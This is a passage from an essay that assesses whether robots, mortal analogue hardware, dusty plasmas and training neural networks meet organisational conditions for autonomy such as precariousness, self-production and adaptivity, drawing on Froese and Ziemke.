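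Froese and Ziemke imagine the robot finding its own food. Its foraging would then keep alive the microbes that power it. This mutual dependence is an advance over a robot that plugs into a wall. But the hurricane has the same kind of dependence, and most of the robot's body is not part of it. If the microbes died, the robot would stop, and someone could add fresh microbes and start it again.

The only parts of EcoBot-II that produce themselves are the bacteria, which are already alive. Melhuish and colleagues therefore describe the combination as a symbiosis. Running on the bacteria's metabolism doesn't make the robot an organism, any more than being pulled by a horse makes a cart one.

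### Robots that take in parts

*Robot Metabolism* (2025), by Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues, describes robots that can change their own bodies. Each module is a motorised bar that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at both ends. A bar can crawl by itself and attach to others. In experiments, bars joined into flat shapes, and some of these folded into tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces). One tetrahedron picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which let it travel downhill about two-thirds faster. The robots could also drop a failed module and take in a working one.

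This comes closer to self-maintenance than EcoBot-II does, because the robot's movement brings in a new bar that restores the robot's ability to move. The researchers supplied everything else, including charged batteries, finished modules and most of the decisions about what to attach where.

If a tetrahedral robot has six bars that each last 60 days on average, it needs a new bar about every 10 days. With 30 spare bars within reach, it runs out after about 300 days and then fails permanently, however skilfully it searches.

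Wyder and colleagues could reply that animals also depend on parts they cannot make. People get vitamin C from food because their cells cannot produce it. But a molecule of vitamin C does very little outside a body, whereas each bar the robot adds already has working motors, a battery and electronics. Adding a bar is more like receiving an organ transplant than digesting a meal. The robot does part of its own assembly, using components it does not produce.

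### Mortal computation

In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving up the usual separation between a program and the hardware that runs it. He suggested using cheap, low-power analogue hardware and having each device learn to work with its own irregularities. What it learned would be useless on any other device and would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton called this *mortal computation*.

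Suppose a circuit is meant to double its input, but slight flaws make one device multiply every signal by 0.8. That device would learn a weight of 2.5, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. A second device from the same factory multiplies signals by 1.25, so with the copied weight it would multiply its input by 3.125 instead of 2. The second device has to learn its own weight, perhaps by imitating the first device's outputs while that device still works.

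The usual training method requires an exact description of how the hardware computes, which nobody would have for such a device. Hinton therefore designed a procedure that adjusts each layer of a network separately, using one pass with real data and one with false data. He tested it on small problems on ordinary digital computers, and the mortal hardware remained a proposal.

Mortality in Hinton's sense differs from precariousness. His device would be irreplaceable, but if its settings survived without power, it could sit on a shelf for a year and then work as before. It would also do nothing to repair itself.

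Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston extended the idea of mortal computation in 2023. They argue that a mortal computer should also act to preserve the body its computation depends on, as an organism does, and they connect this with self-production and Friston's free energy principle. Such a computer would come much closer to meeting the conditions that organisms meet. However, they proposed a theoretical framework and did not build a machine that rebuilds its own circuits.

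### Autonomy in a plasma

A dusty plasma already exists in laboratories, and its pattern cannot be copied off the material that carries it. This is part of its appeal for Hinrichs and colleagues, who propose studying autonomy in these charged gases. Researchers can track every dust grain at once, which allows them to measure entropy production directly. The measurements fit the relation

P(σ = A)/P(σ = −A) = e^(Aτ),

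where σ is the rate of entropy production averaged over a time τ, in units of Boltzmann's constant. If Aτ is 3, the plasma is about 20 times as likely to produce that amount of entropy as to lose it. Driven electrical circuits follow similar relations, so this confirms that the plasma dissipates energy but reveals little about autonomy.

Plasmas also keep traces of their past. The grains freeze into a regular lattice at one pressure and the lattice melts at another, so between those pressures the plasma's state depends on its history. Hinrichs and colleagues distinguish this from heredity, in which copies carry information that affects what they do. They describe an experiment that could reveal heredity, in which researchers would put a sequence of defects into a plasma filament, wait for it to split, and check whether the offspring had copied the sequence and drew energy at a different rate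 as a result. They do not report that anyone has done this.

For comparison, they ran a digital "soup" of short programs that can overwrite one another. In some runs, programs that copied themselves took over and filled the soup with repeats, which made it much easier to compress. The soup therefore shows signs of heredity but does nothing to maintain the computer it runs on, while the plasma helps maintain its underlying hardware but shows no signs of heredity.

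Their abstract states that plasmas satisfy every condition for minimal physical autonomy, which goes beyond the evidence. They tried and failed to measure closure, and they did so in simulations of convection and chemical spots, not of a plasma. They then counted the distinct regions in each pattern and found about 192 in the chemical one and 64 in the convection. They accept that such graininess is not the same as closure. A count like this would also distinguish gravel from boulders, because it reflects only how finely something is divided.

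Their argument that the strings of grains are precarious because they dissolve when the flow of ions stops also doesn't fit Ezequiel Di Paolo's definition, which holds the energy supply fixed. The relevant test is to scatter the grains while leaving the plasma on. Since the grains form their structures spontaneously, they would probably re-form them, as convection cells and metal beads in oil do. A hurricane does not re-form, so it is more precarious than the plasma in this respect.

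Hinrichs and colleagues also claim that a plasma meets Bickhard's stricter standard, which the bacterium meets and the flame does not. Their reason is that the plasma's shape changes as the driving conditions vary, but a flame also changes shape in a draught. To meet the standard, the plasma would have to switch to a different activity because its current one was failing to sustain it, and nothing they report shows that it does.

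### Dissipation in machine learning

Caraffa (2026), in *Dissipative Learning*, applies Prigogine's ideas to ordinary software. The paper argues that a neural network in training meets four conditions for a dissipative structure:

| Condition | In a dissipative structure | In a network, according to Caraffa |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Energy or matter flows through | Batches of data flow through |
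| Far from equilibrium | Order persists | The weights are structured, not random |
| Nonlinearity | Feedback amplifies fluctuations | The network's processing is nonlinear |
| Dissipation | Entropy leaves the system | The network forgets |

The last condition covers *regularisation*, a group of methods that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. During training, for example, weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and dropout switches off random parts of the network.

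Caraffa connects these methods to physics through Rolf Landauer's principle that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Regularisation erases information by making a network forget, so Caraffa concludes that generalising from examples unavoidably dissipates energy.

Weight decay and dropout erase less than they seem to. If weight decay turns a weight of 5 into 4.95, we can divide by 0.99 to recover the 5, so the step has erased nothing apart from rounding. Dropout temporarily switches off parts of the network but keeps their weights in memory. A computer does overwrite old values whenever it updates the weights, but it does so with or without regularisation.

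The energy involved is also tiny. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 trillion bits, and the Landauer limit for erasing them all is about 5 billionths of a joule. A 1,400-watt chip gives off roughly 300 billion times as much heat every second, nearly all of it unrelated to erasing information from the network.

So the dissipation in Caraffa's framework is mostly a property of beliefs. To see how it works, let τ be a system's confidence in an estimate, let new data add to it at a rate r, and let it fade at a rate γ. Then

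dτ/dt = r − γτ,

and confidence settles at r/γ. A system that tracks a changing world needs some fading, or it would become too sure of old information to accept new information. This is a helpful way to think about learning, and it has the same form as a balance between heat gained and heat lost. But nothing needs to flow through the hardware in proportion to τ, and the trained weights keep their structure in a file with no flow at all. A crystal is also structured, and it is at equilibrium.

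Caraffa explicitly avoids claiming that learning *is* dissipation. The paper's main theorem is that, under three assumptions, the best regularisation method measures a change by how much it alters the system's beliefs rather than by how far the numbers move. A shift of 1 in an estimate matters a great deal if the margin of error is 1 and hardly at all if it is 100. One assumption is that the best processes approach the quasi-static limit, in which they run so slowly that they stay close to equilibrium. This suits the mathematics but is an odd fit with Prigogine's theory, which concerns systems far from equilibrium. The framework therefore gives no reason to count a network in training as a physical dissipative structure, or as a better candidate for mind than any other program.

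### Whether a designed origin matters

None of these machines meets all three organisational conditions:

| System | Precariousness | Self-production | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | No | No | Within limits Ashby set |
| Di Paolo's robot | No | No | Within limits its designer set |
| Network that alters its own learning rates | Only in its ability to learn | No | Within limits its designers set |
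| EcoBot-II | In its microbes | In its microbes | In its microbes |
| Modular robots | In part | Assemble ready-made parts | Mostly directed by people |
| Hinton's mortal hardware (proposed) | No | No | Corrects errors on tasks only |
| Dusty plasma | Needs its energy supply, but probably re-forms | No, the grains come from outside | Not shown |

Froese and Ziemke think artificial agents lack an identity that they generate for themselves. They start from Hans Jonas's observation that a feedback mechanism exists whether or not it is running, while an organism exists only as long as it keeps going. A robot, for example, is still the same robot when its battery is flat. They therefore propose that an artificial agent "must be capable of generating its own systemic identity at some level of description", and they also require it to be adaptive.

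They conclude that a designer should have no direct influence on the agent and should instead create conditions in which an agent forms itself. This rules out building an agent part by part. It also rules out relying on artificial evolution, because the designer has to specify the individuals on which selection acts. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll similarly contrasted a watch, whose maker joins finished parts, with a newt, which grows from one cell.

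A self-generated identity would have a practical benefit, because a system that maintained its whole organisation would also maintain the mechanism that does the maintaining. The homeostat regulates the positions of its magnets, but nothing in the machine maintains its switches, which can burn out.

However, the ban on direct design does not follow from the requirement. Froese and Ziemke themselves say that self-production lets us identify a living system by what kind of system it is, regardless of its origin. If a chemist assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule and it then fed, repaired itself and divided, it would meet their requirement as fully as a natural one. An ordinary cell also gets its first membrane and enzymes from outside, from a parent cell, and then takes over their upkeep. A robot that could make new modules from raw materials, along with the tools for making them, would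 be in the same position, so it would not matter that a workshop had built its first modules.

A designed machine might have its designer's goals, but it could also have goals of its own. Breeders shaped sheepdogs to herd, yet a sheepdog's hunger is its own. A self-producing robot could likewise have both a task its makers chose and needs that came from its own upkeep. The ban is better understood as advice, because a designer who specifies every part will probably specify the limits too, instead of letting them arise from the robot's upkeep.

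Froese and Ziemke also concede that their link between precarious existence and having a point of view is not logically necessary and does not explain why there is experience at all. They leave open whether a simulation of a self-producing system could itself be self-producing, and allow that natural agency may have material and energetic requirements of its own. So even building a robot that met both of Froese and Ziemke's requirements would not settle whether machines can be conscious.

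Their argument gives no reason to think such a robot is impossible. Today's machines fail the requirement partly because making parts from raw materials is hard, and partly by design. As Froese and Ziemke note, engineers do not want a machine to fall apart whenever it runs out of power.
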